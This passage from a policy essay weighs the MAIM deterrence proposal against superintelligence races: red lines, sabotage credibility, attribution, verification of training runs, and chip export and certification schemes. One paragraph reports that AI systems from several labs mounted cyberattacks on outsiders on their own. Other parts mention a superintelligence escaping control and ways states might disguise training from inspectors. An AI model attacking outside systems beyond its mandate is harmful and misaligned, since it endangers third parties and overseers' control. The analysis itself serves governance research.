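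Hendrycks has suggested a recursion as a red line, for example thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. Abecassis thinks this leaves almost no margin for error, because some researchers find it plausible that a recursion could reach a decisive advantage before rivals had identified it and responded. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, and that inspections could support earlier red lines if this one proved too late. (Whether rivals could observe it at all is a separate problem, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) stresses.)

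A developer could also approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Abecassis calls this tactic "salami slicing", as do Wildeford and Delaney. A laboratory might automate a tenth of its research, then a quarter, then half, without doing anything obviously different from the month before. Drawing the line earlier would also be difficult. A model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too, so a ban on AI research ability would catch many ordinary products. Developers also often add abilities after the main training run.

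Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no enemy has taken down the power grid. The law also relies on vague words such as "reasonable". Delaney similarly notes that NATO members do not announce exactly when they would shoot down a Russian aircraft, but that Russia would probably be bolder if it knew they never would.

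These comparisons are limited because a recursion could emerge gradually from work that its developers consider normal, whereas both sides can recognize a blackout or a jet over Estonia, even if they disagree about the right response. Hendrycks and Khoja partly accept this, since they reject "AGI" as too empty a threshold. They want governments to clarify the line through talks and say that, if those fail, a mild early attack can show that someone has crossed it.

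An attack can convey that message only if the victim knows who launched it and why. This weakens the claim that MAIM does not depend on attribution. An anonymous attack can delay a project, but the host may mistake it for a technical fault, or blame a criminal or the wrong country. Events in 2026 made such confusion more likely. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that AI systems from several laboratories had mounted cyberattacks on outsiders on their own, and that Britain's AI Security Institute had accidentally launched one while testing a model. If an American data center detected an intrusion from a Chinese laboratory, the White House might not know whether it was a warning from Beijing or an experiment gone wrong.

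Abecassis also finds the proposal circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections nobody knows when to carry out the threat. A government could get around this by threatening targets unrelated to dangerous AI until its rival allowed inspections. He calls this apparently unprecedented, and states would have good reason to resist such blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja describe a gentler route, in which states rely at first on espionage and their existing ability to do damage, and later agree on inspections because both sides prefer them to guessing. That route is possible if espionage is good enough during the early years, but if it is poor, the years before inspections will be the most dangerous.

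### Would a rival carry out the threat?

A threat also fails if the host thinks its rival is bluffing. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the host can threaten back. In 2018 the Trump administration declared that the United States might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might then risk American domination rather than nuclear war. A missile attack on a data center would be even more dangerous for them than a cyberattack.

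Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same American warning to show that ambiguous threats work. But if the warning has kept foreign hackers away from the power grid, it may also keep them away from a data center on which banks or the armed forces depend. The example supports deterrence in general, and it may favor the state hosting the data center over the state threatening to sabotage it.

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, had criticized MAIM in an earlier essay. As Mazarr summarizes it, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and neither would have intelligence good enough to justify starting a war. Each would watch the other's laboratories with near paranoia, in what the essay called "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that bad intelligence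 and sudden breakthroughs could cause a war. But they blame the race to superintelligence, which they say would frighten rivals even if MAIM had never been proposed, and claim that their measures would reduce the danger. That defense works for inspections and regular talks but is less convincing for the threats themselves, because a government that has publicly promised to attack loses face if it hesitates.

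The two sides also disagree about norms. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments treat training a model as normal and a missile attack on a data center as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials grasp the danger, and remark that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. The RAND authors call threats of sabotage coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage may be self-defense, though whether it would be legal is a separate question. Norms can change quickly in a crisis. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Delaney says that once fighting had begun there, attacks on American data centers would seem much less outlandish.

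States already hack one another, so threats of the mildest forms of sabotage are fairly credible. Threats of the most severe attacks are much harder to believe, and a well-protected project might survive anything milder.

The standoff resembles the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses. In a September 2026 Bloomberg column, *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth thinks Chicken fits the AI race better than the stable deterrence of the later Cold War. A driver can win by convincing the other that he cannot swerve. Washington could threaten massive retaliation for any sabotage, which Wildeford and Delaney describe as risky but not obviously worse than a poorly coordinated MAIM. Beijing could threaten to attack any recursion whatever the consequences. Either threat might work alone, but together they could start a war that neither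 government wanted.

### Would sabotage work, and in time?

Threatening to disable an AI project is deterrence by denial, which means convincing a state that it would fail to get what it wants. Strategists usually consider this more stable than deterrence by punishment, which means convincing a state that it would regret succeeding. But denial has to be very reliable when a state has a lot to gain.

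Let *q* be the chance that sabotage stops a project, *W* the gain if the project succeeds, and *S* the extra loss if it is stopped, both compared with having complied. A government that cares only about the expected result will race if

(1 − *q*) × *W* > *q* × *S*,

so sabotage deters it only if *q* is greater than *W* / (*W* + *S*). When the prize and the loss are equal, rivals need a success rate above 50 percent. When the prize is ten times the loss, they need 91 percent, and when it is a hundred times, 99 percent.

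The RAND paper argues that *S* might be close to zero. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, it says that halting a program leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to an attack. A government that would lose its project either way may as well try. This objection is strong if compliance means giving up frontier AI altogether, but weaker if rivals object only to a recursion. A state that avoided one could keep its other AI business and the data centers it runs on, so it would have much more to lose.

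Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAIM would be useful even against a government determined to race. The threat would make it spend money on protection and might push it toward safer methods. If it then refused all talks, its rivals would know its intentions and could justifiably consider "sober next steps". These presumably include heavier attacks, so this part of the reply is about what to do if deterrence fails.

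One critic argued that MAIM has no stable equilibrium, meaning that whatever the two sides choose, at least one would gain by changing its own choice. In the critic's payoff table, the first country to reach superintelligence may win an infinite prize, so racing always beats restraint. If *W* is infinite in the formula, no sabotage success rate below 100 percent can deter anyone, but by the same reasoning a government should accept any war, however destructive, for a tiny chance of the prize. With a finite prize, mutual restraint can be stable if sabotage is reliable enough. The critic is still right that a damaged AI project is a much milder penalty than a destroyed country, which keeps *S* small.

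*W* also has to include the chance of losing control. Suppose a government thinks this chance is 20 percent and that the resulting loss would be four times as large as the prize. Then

0.8 × prize − 0.2 × (4 × prize) = 0,

and the government has no reason to race even if nobody threatens it. A state that shares Yudkowsky's fears therefore needs no deterring. The threat matters for governments that expect to keep control, and they have the largest prize to give up.

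Abecassis doubts that sabotage could be reliable enough. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and go back to an earlier copy. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's centrifuges probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached, and AI chips are spread over many sites and owners. In the war games he had seen, China and the United States regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both kept making progress, only more slowly. He acknowledges that this was a small sample.

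Hendrycks and Khoja make some strong points on the other side. The largest data centers are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat, most laboratories have lax security, and they believe powerful states could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. Defending against all of this would itself delay a project. But their case depends partly on current technology. Wildeford and Delaney expect that a determined government might eventually spread training over many sites or use fortified buildings.

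A delay can be enough to prevent dominance if it affects only the leader. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and loses one month of progress in every three to sabotage. A rival working at full speed catches up after 18 months. If the leader sabotages its rival equally well, as in the war games Abecassis describes, the lead stays at six months however long the attacks continue. Mutual sabotage would give both governments more time in which they might agree to stop, but by itself it would not restore the balance the rival feared losing.

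MAIM's effectiveness depends on how quickly a recursion unfolds. Delaney notes that rivals could miss a very fast one, while a slow one might never produce a decisive lead, so they would have no need to attack. He considers a recursion lasting between months and years the most favorable case for MAIM. Mazarr adds that a state that reaches superintelligence before its rivals strike might be able to prevent the attack. That possibility gives the leader a reason to hurry near the end and its rivals a reason to strike early.

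Abecassis says risk aversion might make deterrence stronger than this arithmetic suggests. Leaders may refuse a gamble that could lose them a vast investment or start a war, even when it looks good on average. He also warns that fear of a rival's victory could make them accept risks they would normally avoid. To make the system firmer, he would move the red line back to the factories that make advanced chips, or to the concentration of computing in data centers, much as MIRI's draft treaty later proposed. Rivals could monitor such a line far more easily, but the loss of benefits would be similar.

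### Assurance for a state that complies

The threat of sabotage gives a government a reason to stop only if stopping protects it from attack. China would have to trust that the United States had also stopped, and both would have to trust that attacks would end when the forbidden work did. That trust is difficult to establish when the line between permitted and forbidden work is vague. A country that stopped recursive AI development but kept 100,000 advanced chips could resume within days, and a nervous rival might prefer to destroy the chips. Delaney thinks China would probably be willing to limit its own projects in return for an American slowdown, because otherwise China's attacks would look like an attempt to win the race.

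Hendrycks and Khoja say that states cannot trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them, and that American promises would not reassure Russia. Patell and Guest criticize them for ignoring the possibility that states could deliberately build trust. A rival may doubt that superintelligence would bring dominance, that the United States will build it first, or that the United States would use it to destroy other governments. Even a modest increase in the last of these doubts might keep the rival from attacking.

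Patell and Guest consider public promises, rules on military use, and written instructions to AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty. They acknowledge that a country that would suffer for breaking a promise today could suffer little once AI had made it enormously rich and powerful, and that its leaders' aims might change as dominance came within reach. American voters also might not punish a president for deceiving China. More ambitious measures, which would make it very difficult to overpower other countries, depend largely on technology that does not exist yet.

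The objection that rivals can never believe one another's promises also applies to MAIM. If it is right, a host has little reason to believe that its rivals will leave it alone once it complies. Inspections would reduce how much trust the host needs, but they cannot show what a government will do next year.

### When a company sets the pace

Most of the MAIM debate treats the United States and China as single actors. Delaney admits that this fits China fairly well but the United States less well, because private companies there make many of the key decisions. The threat would stop a US project only if the government took it seriously, had the legal power to halt the companies, and was willing to use that power.

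Foreign rivals might not care how independent the companies are. Patell and Guest cite research on AlphaGo, the program that Google's DeepMind built to play the board game Go. Chinese military researchers treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. The US government has since given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI military contracts with a ceiling of $200 million, which makes that view easier to believe. A rival could therefore attack an American data center even if the president truthfully denied ordering the training run there.

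Abecassis fears that private control could even weaken restraint, because a government afraid of losing the race may let its companies continue rather than risk spoiling their chance of winning. Delaney expects the opposite once attacks begin, with Washington taking a more active role in managing the danger. Both are plausible, and the outcome may depend on whether officials see sabotage as a warning about AI or as an insult from China. Wildeford and Delaney note that opponents could portray any concession as giving in to blackmail.

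Hindustan Times reports that in September 2026 Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk all called for a slowdown. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, answered that they could slow down without anyone's approval. Amodei argued that the companies would at least need an exemption from competition law, because the authorities might otherwise treat a joint slowdown as collusion. So even willing companies may need their government's help to slow down together. A government that wanted its companies to lead could refuse, and Chinese pressure might only make it more determined.

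The threat of sabotage could also influence companies directly. Investors and insurers might avoid a project that foreign governments had threatened, and executives might choose less provocative research to protect their data centers. But a company's owners could rationally accept a risk that the public would reject, because they would lose only the company's property, while the country might suffer a war. They would be especially likely to accept it if they expected the government to defend them or pay for the damage.

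The threat becomes even less precise when an American company trains its model abroad. If the data center is in the United Arab Emirates, China might attack it because that seems less likely to start a nuclear war than an attack on American soil. The Emirates would then suffer for a decision that the company made and the US government tolerated. They could expel the company, but they might know less about the project than China does.

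MAIM can also restrain only someone who controls the AI and has something to lose. *We're all going to die?*, an essay on AI and international relations from autumn 2026, doubts that theories of nuclear deterrence apply to AI, and points out that terrorist groups are much harder to deter than states. A threat to the host might prevent the creation of a superintelligence, but it would do little about one that had already escaped control. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that a world of mutual sabotage would probably be safer than an open arms race, but that one of the countries could still build a misaligned system.

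### Resilience, or more states with a veto

RAND's alternatives from 2026 would largely abandon the threat of sabotage. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, improve their intelligence, avoid falling far behind, and strengthen their societies against AI-related disasters. Mueller, another of the original RAND critics, and David Frelinger propose a similar plan in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). They would deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to limit the pace of AI progress.

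These plans would lower the risk of a mistaken attack, but a host state would no longer have to answer for what its companies train. That tradeoff is reasonable if Mazarr is right that danger will accumulate gradually and that no country will suddenly dominate. The plans would help much less if a Chinese laboratory lost control of a superintelligence, since well-protected American data centers would not protect anyone from it. The plans also clash with MAIM in practice. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure, which a country that believed in MAIM could see as preparation for a bid for dominance.

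Another proposal from 2026 would extend MAIM to many states. A new international organization would concentrate most frontier computing in a few secure facilities and could cut off access to stop dangerous work there. Member states could also intervene themselves, including through shared off-switches and, in extreme cases, by acting alone. Under the proposal, countries such as France and Britain would begin without waiting for the superpowers. This would protect smaller countries from an agreement between Washington and Beijing that ignored them, and give them some influence over projects they do not host.

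It would also multiply the number of governments that could make a mistake. Suppose each state that can intervene alone has a 2 percent chance per year of doing so because of a false alarm, independently of the others. With two such states, the chance of at least one mistaken intervention in a year is about 4 percent. With 20, it is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33 percent.

As with attacks under MIRI's drafts, requiring several states to agree would reduce mistakes but take longer. Russia poses a particular problem for either version. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries with weak AI programs might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing the rivals' best models. Such a country has few AI projects that others could threaten in return, so deterring it would still depend on the threat of military retaliation.

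## Could anyone tell what a state is hosting?

A government that wants to punish or sabotage a host state first has to locate a large cluster of chips there, establish that the chips are training a model rather than just running one, and show that the run exceeds a limit. If it wants to blame the host's government as well as stop the run, it also has to learn what officials there knew.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), published by MIRI, surveys the available methods in detail. It judges each method on the assumption that the cheat is a state willing to spend billions of dollars. The table gives some of these judgments, with estimates of how long each method would take to develop.

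| Method | What it can show | Main weakness | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips at declared sites | The declared chips are there | Misses undeclared sites | Under 1 year |
| Satellite images | New data centers, chip factories and power plants | Rarely distinguish AI sites from other data centers | Under 1 year |
| Chips report their own location | Roughly where each chip is | A stolen digital key lets another chip pose as the original | 2–4 years |
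| Slow data links between groups of chips | The groups are not training one model together | New training methods may need less data transfer | Under 1 year |
| Power and network readings compared with an approved baseline | The chips are still doing approved work | Inspectors must first see the code | Under 2 years |
| Re-running parts of a declared training run | The run took place as described | Needs a data center that both sides trust | 1–5 years |
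| Tamper-proof processors beside the chips | What the chips are doing | Needs mass-produced new hardware | 2–5 years |

### Finding the chips

Large clusters are fairly easy to see. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs water-cooled chiller plants that are unusually big for a building its size. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that satellites can usually detect such a site. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips is much harder to tell apart from that of other buildings. A hundred chips fit in a 12-meter container and use about as much power as a mid-sized business.

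Satellites can therefore miss clusters that could still break MIRI's main limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,000 H100s would reach in 23 days. The largest cluster MIRI would allow outside monitored sites, 16 H100s, is about 600 times smaller than the smallest that satellites can reliably find. Infrared images show that a building gives off heat, but many factories do too. Scher and Thiergart mention thermal imaging as a possible way to confirm that a data center has been switched off.

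Electricity records have the same limitation. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one. Above 0.1 megawatts, the estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000.

The figure of 10,000 chips rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But if a state hides its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret clusters of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. Some people worry that states could put data centers under the sea. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), it is unclear whether anyone could build them at the scale that frontier training requires, and nobody had seriously investigated how easy they would be to detect.

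Sales records can reveal chips that satellites miss. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the other 4.5 million probably belong to smaller known firms, but Koopmanschap and Barten think roughly a million may be unaccounted for, enough for 100 secret sites with 10,000 chips each. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't show where they are. Epoch has located the data centers for just 15 percent of the chips, although it searched only for the largest sites.

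MIRI's November agreement, proposed by Scher and colleagues, would combine all these kinds of evidence. The police and intelligence agencies of member states would jointly search for existing chips, using mandatory reports from companies, sales records, electricity data, public information, spies, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Officials would also track new chips from the factory, which is more manageable because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. If officials never lose track of a new chip, the search for hidden ones has to succeed only once, when the agreement begins. Any cluster they miss then could remain a danger for years.

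Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to looking for buildings because a state could divide a training run among many sites. Instead of one data center with 100,000 H100s, it could link 20 with 5,000 each. Each would use about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Google has already trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers. A determined state could afford to divide the work even if doing so raised the cost by 30 percent. An inspector who visited one site would then see only a twentieth of the run.

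### Training a model or running one

Running a finished model, called inference, uses the same basic arithmetic as training and often the same chips. The main visible difference is that a data center's power use pulses regularly during training. Thousands of chips compute together, then pause about once a second to exchange their results, and their power use drops by around 30 percent in each pause.

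*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect that pulse. In simulations, five minutes of readings were enough to detect at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of five-minute periods without training. A day contains 288 such periods, so a site doing no training would set off about three false alarms a day. The paper therefore also presents a test that combines a whole day's readings and should wrongly flag only about one such site in a thousand.

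They then tried eight ways of disguising a run, and only one kind often defeated the detector. Its most effective form hid training in 73 percent of five-minute periods, but the day-long test still caught 87 percent of these runs. In a trial with a very small model, this disguise also nearly doubled the computation needed to reach the same result.

This is encouraging, but nobody has yet tried the method on a real data center, and the researchers had no measurements against which to check the inference part of their simulation. The meter also detects only a rhythm associated with training, and servers that process users' prompts in bulk might produce a similar one, as might some programs unrelated to AI. If the host is allowed small training runs, inspectors would also have to work out which run caused the signal.

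Scher and Thiergart had supposed that slowing training by 20 percent might be enough to make it look like inference. The 2026 simulations suggest that disguising training slows it by more than that. But Scher and Thiergart want verification to make a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long, and a state with billions to spend could easily tolerate a run that takes twice as long.

They have more confidence in slow data links. Chips would communicate quickly within a group of about 128 but slowly with other groups. Text from a finished model passes easily through a slow link, whereas training requires the groups to exchange enormous sets of corrections to the model. Inspectors could check the network equipment without seeing any code. But the limits might also block legitimate services that produce images or video, and they would be less effective if developers learned to train with less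 communication.

### Measuring the size of a run

A limit on total FLOP requires inspectors to know how much computation took place. Scher and Thiergart propose "compute accounting", in which the operator records what its chips have done and shows that the unaccounted time is too short for a forbidden run. A thousand H100s would need 23 days to reach MIRI's limit, which is about 6 percent of a year, so their operator would have to account for about 94 percent of the chips' time over the year. With 10,000 chips, the figure would be more than 99 percent.

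Inspectors could check the records by re-running samples of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust. But chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run declared as 10²⁵ FLOP might have used 1.5 × 10²⁵, and inspectors would need to know how much of the difference was repetition. Cryptographic methods might eventually prove what a chip had done without revealing the model, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) still rated them as requiring research and development.

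Electricity use gives only a rough idea of total computation, because some operations consume much more energy than others. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this on Nvidia's older A100 chips. In the worst case, meter readings could not rule out hidden work equal to the chips' full capacity in their declared mode. With additional restrictions and permission to re-run the declared work, the possible hidden share fell to 5.9 percent of capacity. Even that is too much for MIRI's limit. If the same share applied to 1,000 H100s, that hidden capacity could complete a forbidden run in about 200 days.

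### Progress without a large run

Some AI research uses so few chips that outsiders have almost nothing to observe. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the algorithmic innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so a secret project would probably need more chips later and become easier to detect. It is not publicly known how much a shortage of chips would slow such a project.

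Existing models are just as hard to police, since a laboratory can improve or run a copy without a large training run. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the parameters of powerful models inside a few closely watched data centers, but this could work only for models whose parameters have never left their developers.

### What officials knew

None of the physical evidence shows what the host's ministers knew. A customs record for 10,000 chips shows that officials let them into the country, but not that anyone told those officials what the chips were for. Scher and Thiergart mostly avoid this difficulty by assuming that governments will take part in the largest AI projects. Their methods are therefore designed to detect violations, and only a few can help distinguish a guilty government from one that a private company deceived.

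Several of the 28 methods in Scher's 2026 paper would help reveal what a state is hosting. Whistleblowers come first on his list of ways to find secret projects. He would reward them as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. International inspectors could also interview researchers and officials, or search offices and computers with the approval of a judge the host had accepted. Researchers usually write down their ideas and results, so a search may well turn up documents.

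The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff and gives members the right to request short-notice inspections, although none has ever done so. Scher proposes having employees from different parts of a company regularly sign statements that it is doing no forbidden research. A host government could collect these statements, along with its own inspection reports, to show that it had taken reasonable care. But a government secretly helping the company could produce the same paperwork.

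### Could rivals see enough for MAIM?

Most of these methods work only if the host lets someone in. Under MAIM, at least at first, a rival would have to rely on satellites, sales records and spies. In an August 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold argues that such evidence is too poor to support deterrence. Counting chips and data centers can be misleading, because progress also depends on algorithms and data. Senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised by the R1 model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

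A breakthrough could come too fast to detect, and Arnold points out that spies would also have to watch many laboratories, some with several sites. He thinks this is harder for the United States because Chinese laboratories are more difficult to infiltrate, though many Chinese companies reveal some of their progress by publishing their models. Spying itself could also raise tensions, because the access that lets a rival monitor a project also lets it steal from the project.

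He warns that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a rush to superintelligence, or might overlook a powerful new Chinese model design. If each country feared that such a mistake would soon lead the other to attack, each would have a reason to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja give Arnold the same answer they give their RAND critics, that any race to superintelligence would have this problem. They add that states will not hurry to build a verification system without a strong reason, which the threat of sabotage would provide.

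Even inspections might miss an intelligence recursion, which MAIM is supposed to prevent. AI systems would be designing their successors, and much of that work would be inference, so a meter that reliably detects training could still miss it.

### Three inspections or seven?

Two governments may disagree about whether the same evidence is good enough. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives the example of the 1963 negotiations for a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so both sides accepted that foreign inspectors would sometimes have to visit. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven.

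Each government based its number on how much doubt it would accept and how much spying it would risk by admitting inspectors, not on a scientific calculation. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and they never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

Better instruments eventually reduced the doubt about nuclear tests. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the international monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's known tests. The best-known disputed case, a possible test in 1979 called the Vela incident, happened before the network existed. But a training run produces no signal comparable to that of a nuclear explosion, which instruments can detect from thousands of kilometers away.

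Better instruments could make an AI agreement harder to reach. Daley argues that a record detailed enough to prove compliance may also expose commercial or military secrets, and that better analysis of the same record reveals more about both compliance and those secrets. A host might therefore offer less access as inspectors' analysis improved. The problem would be worst for governments in too much of a hurry to wait for newer technical methods. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could read the code directly until those methods are ready, but that code may be among a government's most closely guarded secrets.

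Daley therefore examines a more modest agreement, under which the United States and China would announce large training runs in advance but could still carry them out. He thinks both might accept this if neither expected a small lead to become permanent. A government that expected a lasting advantage would have little reason to warn its rival.

### Two ways to be wrong

A government that demands strong proof will miss some guilty hosts, and one that acts on weak proof will punish innocent ones. Suppose, purely hypothetically, that the world has 1,000 large clusters and that ten are carrying out forbidden runs. A strict standard of proof leads to accusations against 60 percent of the guilty hosts and 0.5 percent of the innocent ones. A loose standard raises these figures to 95 percent and 5 percent. For simplicity, each cluster has a different host. On average, the results would be:

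| | Strict standard | Loose standard |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty hosts accused | 6 | 9.5 |
| Guilty hosts missed | 4 | 0.5 |
| Innocent hosts accused | 5 | 49.5 |

Under the loose standard, five out of six accused hosts are innocent. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the two errors compare. If missing a guilty host is *M* times as bad as accusing an innocent one, the standards do equally well when

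5 + 4 × *M* = 49.5 + 0.5 × *M*,

which gives an *M* of about 13. Someone who expects a missed run to end in human extinction will put *M* far above that and choose the loose standard. A small country that expects to be among the accused will probably prefer the strict one.

The right standard also depends on what follows an accusation. Fairly weak evidence should be enough for an inspection, since a false accusation would only cause inconvenience. But using the loose standard for air strikes would mean bombing about 50 innocent sites. Negotiators could require much stronger evidence for an attack than for an inspection. MIRI's Article XII does not explicitly make this distinction, since its standard is "credible evidence" whether the response is a cyber operation or a missile.

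An inspection can clear an innocent host only if the host allows it. A government may refuse because the building also handles military secrets, and to outsiders that government would look much like one hiding a training run.

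## Could control of chips and trade replace the threat of force?

If a government has only refused to admit inspectors, ending chip sales to it is much easier to justify than bombing a data center. Several proposals would therefore make access to chips and markets depend on how well a country supervises its AI companies. A government that could not show adequate supervision would lose that access, even without proof that it was hiding a forbidden training run.

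### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries and leave each government to regulate its own firms. To be certified, a host state would have to write the agreed safety rules into law and show that it can enforce them. The IAIO would judge this by auditing the country's regulators.

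The rules might require a government to license every model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, every firm that trains such models, and every data center with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. MIRI's drafts would ban training at the same threshold, but these rules would let licensed developers proceed. Data center operators could not sell computing power to unlicensed developers. National regulators would inspect the companies because countries with leading laboratories would be unlikely to let foreign officials study their methods. A small country without such a regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, but it would still have to punish violations itself.

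Under the IAIO, members would ban exports of AI chips to any country without a certificate, and imports of any goods whose supply chains include that country's AI. Each member would have to write these bans into its own law to keep its certificate, so a government that kept up the banned trade would risk losing its own. This is clever, because sanctions often fail when every government hopes that others will bear the cost. But if a very large market left the scheme, other members might follow to keep their access to it.

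Aviation already works somewhat like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet international safety standards and can bar the airlines of those that don't. Governments also act without waiting for a formal finding. In 2015, after a Russian airliner crashed shortly after takeoff from Sharm el-Sheikh in Egypt, Britain stopped its flights to and from the airport within days.

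Trager and colleagues also point to the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that rates countries' controls on money laundering. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. This suggests that countries will change their laws to protect their access to markets. It does not show that money laundering has fallen, which is very hard to measure. A country could likewise have excellent AI laws and still host a firm that evades them. However, if the country lost its certificate because of that firm, all its exporters would suffer, so other businesses would have an interest in strict enforcement.

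The import ban would be difficult to apply because customs officers can count chips in a container but cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car. The scheme also exempts AI that a state builds for its armed forces or intelligence services, so a government could move a dangerous project into its defense ministry and keep its certificate. Trager and colleagues accept this gap because they expect military agreements to take much longer.

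Trade law is probably less of an obstacle. World Trade Organization rules allow restrictions that protect safety or essential security, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily. According to the proposal's appendix, the bans would probably qualify if they followed an agreed international standard and reduced the risk.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar bargain that covers only the most advanced AI chips. A new International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor countries and help determine which ones comply. To comply, a host state would have to regulate frontier training to those standards and keep track of its chips. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", members would refuse to sell large quantities of these chips to any country that did not comply, but could resume sales once it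 did.

The proposed agreement is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material and processing equipment to countries without international safeguards. Belfield thinks chips are easier to control than nuclear goods. Each sensitive item on the nuclear suppliers' lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips are done by only one to three companies. These companies are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so five governments could make the agreement work. It would cover only about one in 400,000 of the world's chips, so it would not affect ordinary electronics.

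These five would have a commercial reason to take part, in addition to their fear of dangerous AI. They would not want to supply a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI companies with lax rules as a tax haven attracts money. According to Belfield, stockpiling chips would not protect a haven for long, because chips improve so quickly that a company without new ones soon falls behind.

That argument is stronger for competition than for safety. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, as Anson Ho's team estimated, then after three years 1,000 old chips can do what once took 27,000. A haven cut off from new chips would by then be far behind the leading companies, but it could still train a model that other governments had considered intolerable three years earlier.

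### ControlAI's conditional agreements

Both proposals ask early members to accept limits that their rivals might ignore. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Miotti's group, ControlAI, tried to avoid this problem in 2026. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, they oppose a US-only ban on new data centers, arguing that companies would move abroad, for example to the United Arab Emirates, or get more out of their existing chips. They cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, that the early language model GPT-2 may have cost about $43,000 to train originally, and that training an equivalent now costs about $73.

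They think any country could sensibly ban ASI on its own, because an uncontrollable system endangers the country that builds it. Chips and existing models are different because armies and businesses depend on them. Governments would limit these only through agreements that take effect once enough countries have joined, so that none has to go first.

The host would have to prevent ASI, observe the agreed limits on chips and models, and allow monitoring. The members would verify one another, and the article names no court or agency to settle disputes. A country that built data centers above a certain size might face export controls. One that automated too much of its economy, or put general-purpose AI in its military chain of command, might face sanctions, tariffs or a trade embargo. But Leahy and Alfour also recognize a right to self-defense against countries that pursue ASI, so they do not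 rule out force.

The size of the critical mass determines whether an agreement can take effect without a large power. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the United States has 60 percent of the world's frontier AI chips, China has 15 percent and everyone else has 25 percent. If the agreement takes effect once its members hold 80 percent, it could begin without China, and American companies would face limits that Chinese companies did not. Raising the threshold to 90 percent would prevent that, but it would also let either China or the United States block the agreement by staying out.

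### What export controls have achieved

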